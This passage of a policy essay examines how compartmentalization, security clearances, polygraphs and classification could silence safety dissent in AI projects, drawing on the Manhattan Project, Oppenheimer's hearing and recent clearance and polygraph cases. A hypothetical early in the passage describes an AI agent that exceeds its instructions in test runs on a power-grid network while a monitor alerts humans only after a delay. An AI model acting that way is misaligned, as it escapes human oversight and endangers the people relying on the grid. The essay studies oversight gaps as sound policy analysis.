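The terms are stricter about how the assessors can use information from staff. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The assessors also can't access the company's internal chat system. Balesni, Korbak and Wang all objected that the arrangement would make it easy for OpenAI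 to hide things.

Requiring confirmation is a reasonable protection against rumours and misunderstandings. But an employee may turn to an outside assessor because managers dispute the concern, and their company would then decide whether to confirm it. At Anthropic, by contrast, an employee with Balesni's worry could tell METR that a model's written reasoning had become less useful, but probably could not describe the design they thought was responsible.

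## Whether staff in separate compartments can judge the whole project

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed already knew the facts that worried them, and their dispute with the company was about what they had told outsiders. In a project divided into compartments, staff might never learn enough to become worried. To judge whether a model is safe to use, someone has to combine facts from several tasks: what the model can do, how it behaved in tests, what would stop it if it misbehaved, and how people will use it.

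### How acceptable facts can add up to a danger

In a hypothetical example, a company is preparing an AI agent for a customer that runs a power grid, and four employees each know one of the relevant facts.

| Employee | What they know | Why it does not alarm them |
|---|---|---|
| Capability researcher | The model can break into software that controls industrial equipment | Earlier models could too, and the company kept them away from such equipment |
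| Tester | The model exceeded its instructions in 3 of 200 test runs | The previous model did so twice as often, and a monitor will watch the new one |
| Monitoring engineer | The monitor alerts a person about 20 minutes after a suspicious action | The engineer assumes customers will use the model to draft code, which people check before running it |
| Product manager | The agent will carry out 1,000 tasks a day on the grid's control network, without human approval | Each safety team has reported acceptable results |

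Three failures in 200 runs is a rate of 1.5 per cent. If that rate held in use, the agent would exceed its instructions about 15 times a day on a network it can attack, and nobody would hear about it for 20 minutes. The real rate might be much lower or higher. Anyone who had all four facts would want to find out the real rate before the launch, but none of the four employees has a reason to ask.

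A need-to-know rule also makes it hard for them to find each other. The tester may not know that the product manager's compartment exists. To ask how the customer will use the model, the tester would have to show that the testing required an answer. The best reason for asking is that the use might be dangerous, and the tester can't show that without knowing what the use is. A manager can easily dismiss one person's complaint about a 1.5 per cent failure rate, but would find it harder to dismiss four people who had shared what they knew.

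Whether staff can judge the whole project also matters for whistleblowing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check that others are keeping an agreement. It rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because much depends on how many accomplices a violation has and how loyal they are. Compartments could leave many people helping with a violation but only a few able to recognize it. Those few would probably be senior managers, who may also have the most to lose from a delay.

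### What Groves's compartments kept apart

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is a real-world test of this mechanism. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, wanted everyone to understand their own part of the work thoroughly and nothing else, according to a memoir extract in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025). The Nuclear Museum explains that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves knew that intelligence services learn a great deal by piecing together scraps of published information, and his rules made doing this just as hard for his own staff.

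The clearest example of what staff missed because of this separation is the danger of the bomb's radiation. Malloy's *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* traces what staff in different parts of the project knew before Hiroshima. Health researchers at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Hanford had found that radiation could cause delayed and irreversible harm, but they knew very little about the weapon. The designers at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, knew little or nothing of these findings, and most physicists still thought that the body could recover from radiation damage. Someone who combined the two groups' knowledge could have roughly forecast the effects on survivors.

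Nobody gave President Truman or Secretary of War Henry Stimson such a forecast. The committee that recommended targets had no expert on the biological effects of radiation and planned around the bomb's blast. On August 24, 1945, two health scientists at Oak Ridge checked a newspaper story about radiation sickness in Japan against data gathered before the bombing and concluded that the Japanese reports were mostly trustworthy. They could have warned of radiation sickness before the attack if someone had asked them and told them enough about the weapon.

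Compartments were only part of the cause. Malloy also blames the rush to finish the bomb and the habit of measuring weapons by their blast. Even Groves, who could see everything, got it wrong. On July 25, the head of his medical section set out strict conditions for sending American troops through an area after a nuclear explosion. Five days later, Groves told the army's chief of staff that troops could probably cross immediately, on foot if necessary. Groves later admitted that he had used compartments not only for security but also to control the scientists and make them "stick to their knitting".

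No one can know whether better information would have changed Truman's decision. He did not think poison weapons were appropriate, and the historian Alex Wellerstein discusses on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, whether Truman might have objected to the bomb if he had thought of it as partly poisonous. Malloy thinks better information might at least have influenced the discussion of how to use the bomb.

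### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Scientists nonetheless organized dissent inside the project. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff the next day. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes the burst of activity that followed.

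By June 11, seven of the Chicago staff, chaired by the physicist James Franck, had written a report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack could ruin the chance of an international agreement to prevent nuclear war. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The report carried a Secret stamp and an Espionage Act warning, and a censor later inked over some of its sentences.

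Even so, the report moved quickly. Compton sent it to Stimson on June 12, and Stimson asked a panel of four leading project scientists, including Compton, for their view. They replied on June 16 that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016, *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power*). The public could not read the report until May 1946.

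Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the bomb project and served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach Truman directly. He had worked out that a test was near when the project suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. On July 4, he sent an early version of a petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, with a covering letter marked Secret. The same day, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a meeting that Szilard had requested in 1943. Groves was looking for a breach of secrecy to use against Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*).

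*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), in its final version of July 17, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and had refused. Szilard's Chicago co-signers ranged from research assistants and a technician to the director of the biology division. Howard Gest, a chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, later examined the originals. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts 67 signatures from Chicago, at least 67 on a separate Oak Ridge version and 18 on an earlier draft, or about 152 in all.

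More people might have signed the petition if they had been able to see it. According to an account that Gest quotes, military authorities at Oak Ridge stopped it from circulating because it implied that the bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it.

Szilard reluctantly agreed to use official channels. On July 19 he gave the signed sheets to Compton, who passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's subordinate. Nichols sent them to Groves on July 25, and Groves had them delivered to Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. A War Department memorandum gives three reasons for not forwarding them to Truman: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to speak through their panel, and the president was abroad.

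Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers, partly to encourage scientists to keep to "proper channels". But his covering letter claimed that, taken together, they generally supported the existing plan. He cited a poll of Chicago scientists in which 15 per cent wanted the most effective military use and 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. In a later book he added the two figures and wrote that 61 per cent had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In the same poll, 72 per cent favoured a demonstration, in Japan or the United States, before full use. Groves's office controlled both how the papers reached Washington and how they were summarised, so a reader there could easily have misunderstood what the scientists wanted.

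After the bombings, Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it reclassified as Secret. An army officer suggested in a letter to Szilard that readers might otherwise conclude there had been dissension in the project. According to Gest, the government did not declassify the petition until September 1958.

### Compartments, timing and rank

Defenders of secrecy can fairly point out that about 150 people signed a protest inside one of the most secret projects in history. Compartments don't obviously explain why the protest failed. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its advice to attack without warning. He made his case to Truman in person but didn't change the plan. If a senior official who had heard the committee's discussions couldn't change it, the petition would probably have failed even if Truman had read it. Gest agrees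 with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum.

The contrast between the sites also counts against blaming compartments for the lack of protest. Los Alamos had the freest discussion, because Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings, but most of the recorded protest came from Chicago and Oak Ridge. Arms Control Wonk (2011) offers a simpler explanation, that the Chicago laboratory had finished its main task, so its scientists had more time and distance to reconsider their work. The comparison is imperfect because Oppenheimer discouraged the petition at Los Alamos.

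Still, secrecy partly explains the timing. Compton told the Chicago staff about the committee's recommendation only after the committee had agreed on it, and they produced a detailed objection nine days later. If he had briefed them in early May, the committee could have read their report before deciding. On this evidence, the restrictions made the protest later and smaller than it might have been, but rank and momentum probably decided the outcome.

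The petition is also an easier case than many AI risks would be. To object on moral grounds, the Chicago scientists only needed to know that their government planned to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They didn't need to see the bomb's design. The radiation findings are closer to the power grid example, because the danger to survivors became clear only when someone combined health research with knowledge of the weapon. The compartments did more damage in that case, and a petition couldn't have made up for it because the people who might have written one didn't know what to object to.

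### OpenAI's "information tenting"

Some AI companies have already adopted compartments of their own. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using a policy called "information tenting". Under this policy, fewer employees could see sensitive information, such as new algorithms, or enter the spaces where colleagues were allowed to discuss it, according to Wilkins's summary of the report in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. The report relied on unnamed people close to the company, who said the changes accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

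While OpenAI was developing o1, its late-2024 reasoning model, only staff approved for the project could discuss it in shared office areas. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person as complaining, "You either had everything or nothing." The company has since refined the policy.

None of these reports describes a safety problem that tenting concealed. An all-or-nothing tent may have an advantage, because the people inside can compare what they know. Dividing it into smaller tents would give a spy less to steal but could separate the tester from the product manager. OpenAI has more recently kept its most sensitive work in separate code repositories, which might separate staff in the same way, depending on who can open more than one.

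It also matters who is responsible for putting the facts together. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and assigned areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for these areas all report to its head of safety. The dispute is about how the work is organized, and neither side claims that anyone lost access to information. But if specialists in separate teams assess different risks, the head of safety has to know enough about all of those risks to notice a dangerous combination.

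### What access across compartments would require

A project could let a few safety staff see into every compartment, and the Manhattan Project came close to doing this at least once. Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that Los Alamos sent him to warn the plant at Oak Ridge that too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction.

In Feynman's account, quoted by Chemjobber (2013), Oppenheimer named the people at Oak Ridge with the technical ability to understand the problem and told Feynman to make sure they came to the meeting. If they weren't there, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. His permission to speak would have achieved much less without a competent audience and a threat that the plant's managers had to take seriously.

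Safety staff at an AI project would need similar support. They would also need a full list of compartments, including the code names, since they can't ask to see work they don't know exists. They would need access while leaders were still deciding how to use a model, which is when the Chicago scientists could have done the most good. Other employees would need to be able to approach them without a manager's permission, so that the tester in the power grid example could report a result that seemed minor and someone else could connect it to the planned use.

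Groves's mistake about the troops shows that access alone is not enough. The reviewers would also need expertise in several fields, enough time to use it, and a way to send their conclusions to the final decision-maker in their own words. Nichols's covering letter is a good reason not to let a project manager summarize those conclusions. Formal dissent panels might provide that route to the decision-maker, but someone would still need the power to delay a launch while the panel considered the objection.

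All this makes a project less secure. A reviewer with access to everything would be the kind of insider that RAND's stricter security levels are meant to rule out, and an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. A project could reduce the risk by showing reviewers a model's test results, safeguards and planned uses but few details of how engineers built it, though it would still be hard to decide how much of the architecture to show them.

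A smaller group of reviewers is easier to protect from spies but also easier for leaders to control. If the project's director could withdraw reviewers' access, a reviewer who objected might lose the information needed to support the objection.

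## Whether clearances and polygraphs would be used against critics

If the work were classified, a safety reviewer with access to every compartment would depend on the government for that access. The government could shut the reviewer out by suspending their security clearance, and a failed polygraph could give officials a reason to do so. American officials have used both tools on scientists, soldiers and intelligence staff for decades, so there is a record of how critics have fared, though it comes from weapons and intelligence work, not from AI companies.

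### How losing a clearance ends a job

When an official suspends a researcher's clearance, the company has to take the researcher off classified work even if it disagrees with the suspension. A researcher who is moved to work that doesn't require a clearance loses influence and access to information. If the company has no such work, the researcher loses the job without being dismissed for misconduct.

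William Greene, the general manager of a private defence company, lost his job in 1953 after the Navy told the company to keep him away from classified work because of his alleged contacts with communists. Classified work was the company's main business, so he could not manage it without access. In Greene v. McElroy (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized officials to deny him access based on statements from informants he could not question. Since 1960, an executive order has entitled contractors' staff to written reasons for a denial of access and, with some exceptions, a hearing.

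Courts have been much less willing to judge whether the reasons are good. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy base in Washington state that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance in 1983, citing convictions for assault and a gun offence, two older convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. It treated every job at the base as sensitive, so it could not reassign him there, and it removed him before its own appeals board had ruled. Egan then appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews federal dismissals.

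The Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) is still the leading decision on what an outside body reviewing a clearance denial may do. It may check that the job required a clearance, that the agency denied one, and that the agency followed the right procedure, but not whether the denial was justified. The justices reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about what someone might do, that no one has a "right" to one, and that outsiders lack the expertise to say how much risk is acceptable. An agency can even refuse someone for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. An official who wanted to remove a critic could therefore cite a security doubt without having to invent an offence.

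Lower courts have mostly followed this approach. In OpenJurist's *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a woman who had lost her clearance argued that the government had denied her due process, and the trial court dismissed her case for lack of jurisdiction. The federal appeals court that covers California, where most frontier AI companies are based, upheld the dismissal in 1990. Hegab, an employee of a mapping and satellite intelligence agency, later claimed that officials had revoked his clearance on unconstitutional grounds. The judge said that deciding this claim would require reviewing the merits of the revocation, which Egan "flatly prohibited", according to FAS's *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”*. On that reasoning, a court can't examine why officials revoked a clearance, even if their motive is all the employee is challenging.

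The limit on court review has a narrow exception. A Justice Department brief describes a case in which the court refused to review a revocation but did consider the employee's complaints about unfair procedure, because the Supreme Court had accepted that judges may hear some "colorable" constitutional claims, meaning ones with a plausible legal basis. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) argues that Egan was originally about what Congress meant in a single statute, and that officials have since used it to claim far broader powers. The Egan opinion also says that courts defer to the executive "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could give staff on an AI project an outside appeal.

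### What the ban on retaliation covers

Before 2012, a cleared employee who suspected retaliation could contest only the clearance decision itself, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers. Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama signed that year, bars agencies from restricting someone's access to classified information in retaliation for a protected disclosure. Employees can complain to their agency's inspector general, according to the federal guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*.

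A later president could withdraw the directive, but Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014. Section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code protects staff who lawfully tell a supervisor, the head of the agency, an inspector general or the Director of National Intelligence about certain kinds of wrongdoing, including lawbreaking, mismanagement, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It also protects some disclosures to Congress. Congress extended the ban to contractors' employees in 2018, so it should cover a cleared researcher at an AI company who reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

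The protection may come too late to matter. An employee can't appeal a suspension of a year or less that an agency imposes for an investigation, and the head of the agency can certify that a longer one is needed. AI companies often release several models in a year, so a researcher whose access was suspended for objecting to one model might not be able to appeal until after the company had replaced it.

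When an appeal is possible, it begins inside the agency that made the decision, and the law requires the agency to give "utmost deference" to its own assessment of the threat to national security. The ban also covers only disclosures to listed recipients, who do not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher who thought only that leaders should delay a training run by three months might also struggle to show mismanagement or a specific danger, rather than a difference of opinion.

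The ban applies to "agency personnel", so it is doubtful that it restrains a president who personally orders a revocation. Staff also have to know about the ban. *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the Justice Department and the FBI needed to make employees more aware of their rights.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, is the best-known scientist to lose a clearance after opposing a weapon. In 1949 he chaired a group of scientific advisers who recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved the programme anyway. In December 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of its charges concerned his friendships with communists, which the government had largely known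 about when it cleared him before. But one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It read FBI files that his lawyers could not see, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations with them. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. He remained head of an academic institute but lost his influence on nuclear policy.

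It is well documented that officials put J. Robert Oppenheimer's policy advice on a list of security charges and then gave him an unfair hearing. It is reasonable to infer that he lost his clearance because of that advice, but the Atomic Energy Commission's majority said he had been entitled to his opinion about the hydrogen bomb and based its decision on his character and associations. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the process had broken the commission's own rules.

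Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest against the revocation of Oppenheimer's clearance, so the case doesn't clearly show that revoking one critic's clearance silences everyone else. But they were defending one of the most famous physicists in the country after a public scandal, and few AI safety researchers could expect that kind of support.

### Revocations since 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of about fifty former officials, nearly all of whom had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. Two months later he ordered agencies to do the same to more than a dozen others, including Joe Biden and New York attorney general Letitia James, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest". The order, which Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he’ll sue Trump administration* (2026) describes,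 also named Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented a whistleblower in the events that led to Trump's first impeachment.

Zaid sued, calling the revocation "retribution against an attorney for representing clients adverse to the government". In December 2025, a federal judge blocked the revocation, but left agencies free to revoke his clearance through the normal process. He had his access back by January, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). So courts can block some revocations despite Egan, at least when a president skips the usual procedure. But even Zaid, who specializes in such cases, needed most of a year to regain his access.

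The most relevant precedent for AI companies is the case of Chris Krebs, who ran the government's cybersecurity agency in Trump's first term and publicly rejected claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance and to suspend those of people at organizations associated with him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. The company said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected little effect on its business, but Krebs still resigned a week later. An AI company with hundreds of cleared staff on a government project would have much more to lose, and so a strong reason to get rid of a critic on its staff before the government acted.

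Trump also issued orders against several law firms that had employed or represented his opponents, including orders to suspend the clearances of the firms' staff. Federal judges struck down four of these orders in 2025, and the government appealed. Here too, the orders threatened everyone at the firm, including people with no part in the original dispute.

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, posted the names of 37 more people on social media. Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, learned from a friend's email that he was among them. The Steady State and Hannah (2026) say in *Purged by Tweet* that he received no specific allegation and that the purge was meant to frighten everyone still serving into silence. Hannah is a good witness to how officials treated him, but he can only infer their intent.

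The most recent case is closer to a safety dispute. In July 2026, Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, told the New York Times that the jet from Qatar that Trump was using as Air Force One lacked some security and communications features because "time didn't permit all the normal Air Force One modifications". On August 7, the Pentagon announced that it was revoking his clearance for disclosing classified information about the aircraft. Former secretaries usually keep their clearances so they can advise the government or work for contractors, according to Military Times' *Pentagon revokes security clearance from Biden’s Air Force secretary* (2026).

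Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and plans to sue. His lawyer, Zaid, says the Pentagon has not specified which information it means. Losing his clearance would be an ordinary consequence of revealing classified information, but if he revealed none, the Pentagon punished an expert for warning that a rushed schedule had compromised safety. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and a court that follows Egan strictly may refuse to examine the question.

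About four million Americans hold clearances, and these announcements named little more than a hundred people. Most were former officials or political opponents of the president, not engineers with a technical complaint. That small share understates the risk for someone who publicly criticizes the government, because most of the four million never have. The cases show that recent officials have been willing to use clearances against named critics, but not how often an ordinary employee with a safety concern would be treated the same way.

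### Who would be left in the room

Even if officials never punished a critic, a clearance requirement would change who was present when a project made its decisions. The government normally clears only citizens, so foreign researchers would need a Limited Access Authorization, which covers information only up to Secret. If a project classified its most important work at the next level, Top Secret, its foreign researchers would have to leave that work regardless of their loyalty. Naturalized citizens could apply for clearance, but an engineer born in China might lose access because her parents live there, a case similar to the Supreme Court's example in Egan.

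If a company had ten specialists in detecting whether a model is hiding its goals, and six were foreign nationals, a clearance requirement that excluded them would leave four to examine the same models. If one of the four found something alarming, fewer colleagues could check it or back the complaint. The rule would remove reviewers just when Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a project would need many more of them, even though it would not be aimed at dissent.

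The people who stayed might be a little freer to object, because citizens don't depend on an employer for the right to stay in the country. A foreign employee on a common type of work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The company could also move its excluded specialists to safety research that doesn't need classified information. They might do valuable work, but they could not comment on a model they weren't allowed to see.

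### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records bodily reactions that may be stronger in people who are lying, but also in people who are frightened or angry. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council imagined using a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 to screen 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. With that index, a randomly chosen liar would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. The council thought that real screening tests were less accurate.

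An agency has to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing a polygraph. The table shows results for a strict threshold, which catches most spies, and a lenient one, which passes most loyal staff.

| Result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
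| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

With the strict threshold, almost 1,600 loyal people come under suspicion in order to catch eight spies. With the lenient one, most loyal staff pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. No threshold avoids both problems, because spies are so rare that even a small error rate among loyal staff means more loyal people fail than there are spies. In *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies, the council's parent body, summarized the conclusion that the government should not rely on polygraphs to identify spies among applicants or staff.

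At the same error rates, the strict threshold would flag about 80 loyal researchers in an AI project with a core team of 500 and one spy, and would still have a one in five chance of missing the spy. The project could hardly suspend 80 people at once, so a security officer would have to choose whom to investigate first. An employee who had recently argued with the project's leaders would be an easy choice. Retaliation would then be hard to prove, because the employee had failed the test.

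Some of the council's other findings suggest that critics might be more likely to fail a polygraph. There is evidence that truthful people can react much as liars do when others believe they are guilty. A researcher who knew her managers thought her disloyal might well be in that position. Screening questions are also vague, such as the council's example, "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" Someone who had permission to talk to an outside evaluator, but was never told exactly what they could discuss, might not know the answer.

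Polygraphs work better when investigators ask about a specific event. The National Research Council found that they can then tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. In one of its examples, half of the people tested are guilty, and someone who fails has an 81 per cent chance of being guilty. With the same test, that chance falls to about 0.4 per cent if only one person in 1,000 is guilty.

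A leak investigation falls between these examples. Suppose one of 50 people with access to a document gave it to a reporter. At the error rates in the council's example, the test would have an even chance of catching the leaker and would also flag about six innocent colleagues. Anyone who failed would be about eleven times as likely to be innocent as guilty. The council therefore recommended that agencies treat a failed screening test only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

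### How polygraphs could reach company staff

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from polygraphing their staff, but it lets a company ask an employee to take a test when it is investigating a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage, and reasonably suspects that employee. The company must explain its suspicion in writing. It can't ask about political beliefs, and it can't dismiss someone for failing or refusing the test unless it has other evidence.

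These limits mostly do not apply when the government does the testing. The act exempts government employers, and it lets federal agencies test Pentagon contractors' staff for counter-intelligence purposes. Agencies can also test contractors' staff who work for the main intelligence agencies or have access to Top Secret information or special access programmes, which are classified projects with extra restrictions. If an AI company took on such work, government examiners could test the staff who did it, and the act's ban on political questions would not apply.

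Polygraph testing can also spread quickly. The Energy Department's programme covered an estimated 800 employees before Congress widened it to 13,000 in October 1999 and to about 20,000 the following year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Harris and Harris think the same department might have to oversee an AI project, and Sella Nevo wants AI data centres modelled on its national laboratories. Both proposals draw on an institution that has tested staff on a large scale, though neither requires polygraphs.

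### Polygraphs in recent leak investigations

In April 2025, FBI Director Kash Patel ordered polygraphs to identify employees who had leaked information to the press. A spokesperson said the leaks might have damaged the bureau's security protocols, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). Such damage would be legitimate to investigate, but the bureau apparently went further. Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, relays a New York Times report that examiners asked a senior employee whether they had said anything negative about Patel. Examiners questioned another to find out who had told journalists about Patel's unusual request for a service weapon.

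If the report is right, the FBI used a security tool to look for criticism of its director, Kash Patel. The evidence comes from unnamed sources, and the FBI declined to comment. *N.Y. Times, FBI employees’ loyalty tested by lie detector* (Adnkronos, 2025) notes that dozens of officials had to take polygraphs, but that it is unclear how many were asked about Patel. Michael Feinberg, a former senior agent in Virginia, has said under his own name that the bureau threatened him with a polygraph over his friendship with Peter Strzok, whom it had fired after he sent messages criticizing Trump. Feinberg resigned without taking the test.

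In May 2026, MS NOW reported that Patel had ordered polygraphs for more than two dozen members of his security detail and other staff, after an article in The Atlantic about his alleged drinking. Patel told the Senate, "I don't order any polygraph tests", but people familiar with the tests told the New York Times that he had ordered them. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FBI Director Kash Patel targets press* (2026) records both accounts.

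According to Defense One's *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025), Patel has also waived polygraphs for his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other senior appointees, though the bureau normally requires the test for access to its most sensitive information. A leader who can decide whom to test and whom to excuse can apply the rules more strictly to critics than to allies.

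In spring 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team polygraphed members of his Pentagon staff to find leakers. Patrick Weaver, an adviser with close ties to the White House, feared that he would be next and complained to officials there. His complaint led to a phone call that ended the tests, according to Lamothe and Nakashima in *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House*. An AI researcher facing a polygraph would be unlikely to have similar access to the White House.

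The tests returned on a larger scale in August 2026. Investigators polygraphed about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which plans and coordinates military operations, over leaks about missile shortages during the war with Iran. They asked whether staff had given classified information to the press, according to Swan, Entous and Haberman's *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*. On those facts, the tests were part of a leak investigation, not a hunt for critics. But the leaks were about a serious weakness that the government did not want to discuss. People familiar with the tests also thought they were partly meant to deter others from talking to journalists, according to Hindustan Times' *Lie detectors, 50 officials and a leak hunt*. The Joint Staff has between 1,500 and 2,000 members, so most were not tested but could see what happened to their colleagues.

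The threat of a polygraph can put pressure on people. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* reports that the attorney general's chief of staff told a group of political appointees at the Justice Department that one of them was leaking. The leaker had 48 hours to confess, and anyone who stayed silent might face a polygraph.

### The Pentagon's plan for a new polygraph

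The Pentagon is spending $31 million on a modernized polygraph, according to budget documents that Defense News examined. The money covers AI that would score results and help examiners make decisions, thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow, and other sensors that don't touch the body. Internal slides also describe research on AI meant to detect deception in a person's speech or writing. The Air Force trained an early version partly on posts from Twitter and Reddit.

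After Defense News asked about criticism of these ideas, the agency responsible for vetting said its current research does not include chatbots or the analysis of voices or facial expressions. It did not address other kinds of AI that analyse language.

A more accurate test would help loyal employees, who would be less likely to fail by mistake, but there is little sign of one so far. Research suggests that AI analysis of speech, voices or faces detects lies about half the time, which is no better than guessing. One slide sets a goal of 75 per cent accuracy in interpreting a person's feelings, which is different from detecting lies. Examiners might also trust a computer's score more than it deserves. An employee can argue that an examiner misread a chart or was biased, but may find it much harder to challenge a score that nobody present can explain.

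### Deterrence, and its effect on honest staff

Polygraphs have helped catch spies. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Russia, failed a routine test in late 1995, and the FBI arrested him a year later. But another CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, passed two tests while spying for Moscow. A project guarding something as valuable as frontier model weights might reasonably use polygraphs for even a poor chance of catching someone like Nicholson, provided it didn't assume that everyone who passed was loyal.

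The National Research Council also thought that polygraphs could deter violations and discourage unsuitable applicants. The tests can also prompt admissions. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA and took about a dozen polygraphs himself, writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that an examiner's hint about an odd reading has led strong applicants to volunteer old drug use, minor security lapses and undeclared relationships. These effects depend on people believing that the test works, so they can occur even when the test is inaccurate.

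Polygraphs could deter staff from reporting concerns outside the project. An engineer who wants to warn a congressional committee would expect the same questions about unauthorized contacts as one who plans to sell secrets. Even if she has done nothing wrong, she can't be sure of passing, and she might decide it is safer not to contact the committee. A project could reduce this fear by telling examiners not to ask about contacts with approved recipients of complaints, though staff would have to believe that examiners obeyed.

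It is very hard to know how many people such fears silence. Zaid, Kendall and Hannah all kept speaking after they lost their clearances, but they were already established in their careers, and anyone who decided to keep quiet would not appear in the news.

Experience at the nuclear weapons laboratories is evidence that staff would not all stay silent. In October 1999, a panel of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories studied the Energy Department's plans for polygraphs and concluded that "national security is likely to decrease" if the department went ahead, according to a passage that FAS quotes. Continuing opposition from laboratory employees was part of the reason Congress asked the National Academies for an independent review in 2001. These employees held highly sensitive jobs, and some were objecting to a test they might have to take themselves. They could organize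 because Congress had debated the programme openly and published its terms. Staff on an AI project would find it harder to organize if the project classified its own vetting rules.

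## What classification would leave of the legal routes to the outside

Most of what frontier AI companies know is commercially secret, not classified. How far classification would restrict dissent therefore depends first on which AI research the government could classify.

### How private research could become classified

Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets the rules for most classified information. To classify information, an authorized official must find that it fits one of eight categories and that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Two of the categories could easily cover AI: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to it. But the government must also own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the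 government. A training method that a company develops with its own staff and money does not meet this requirement, however useful it would be to China.

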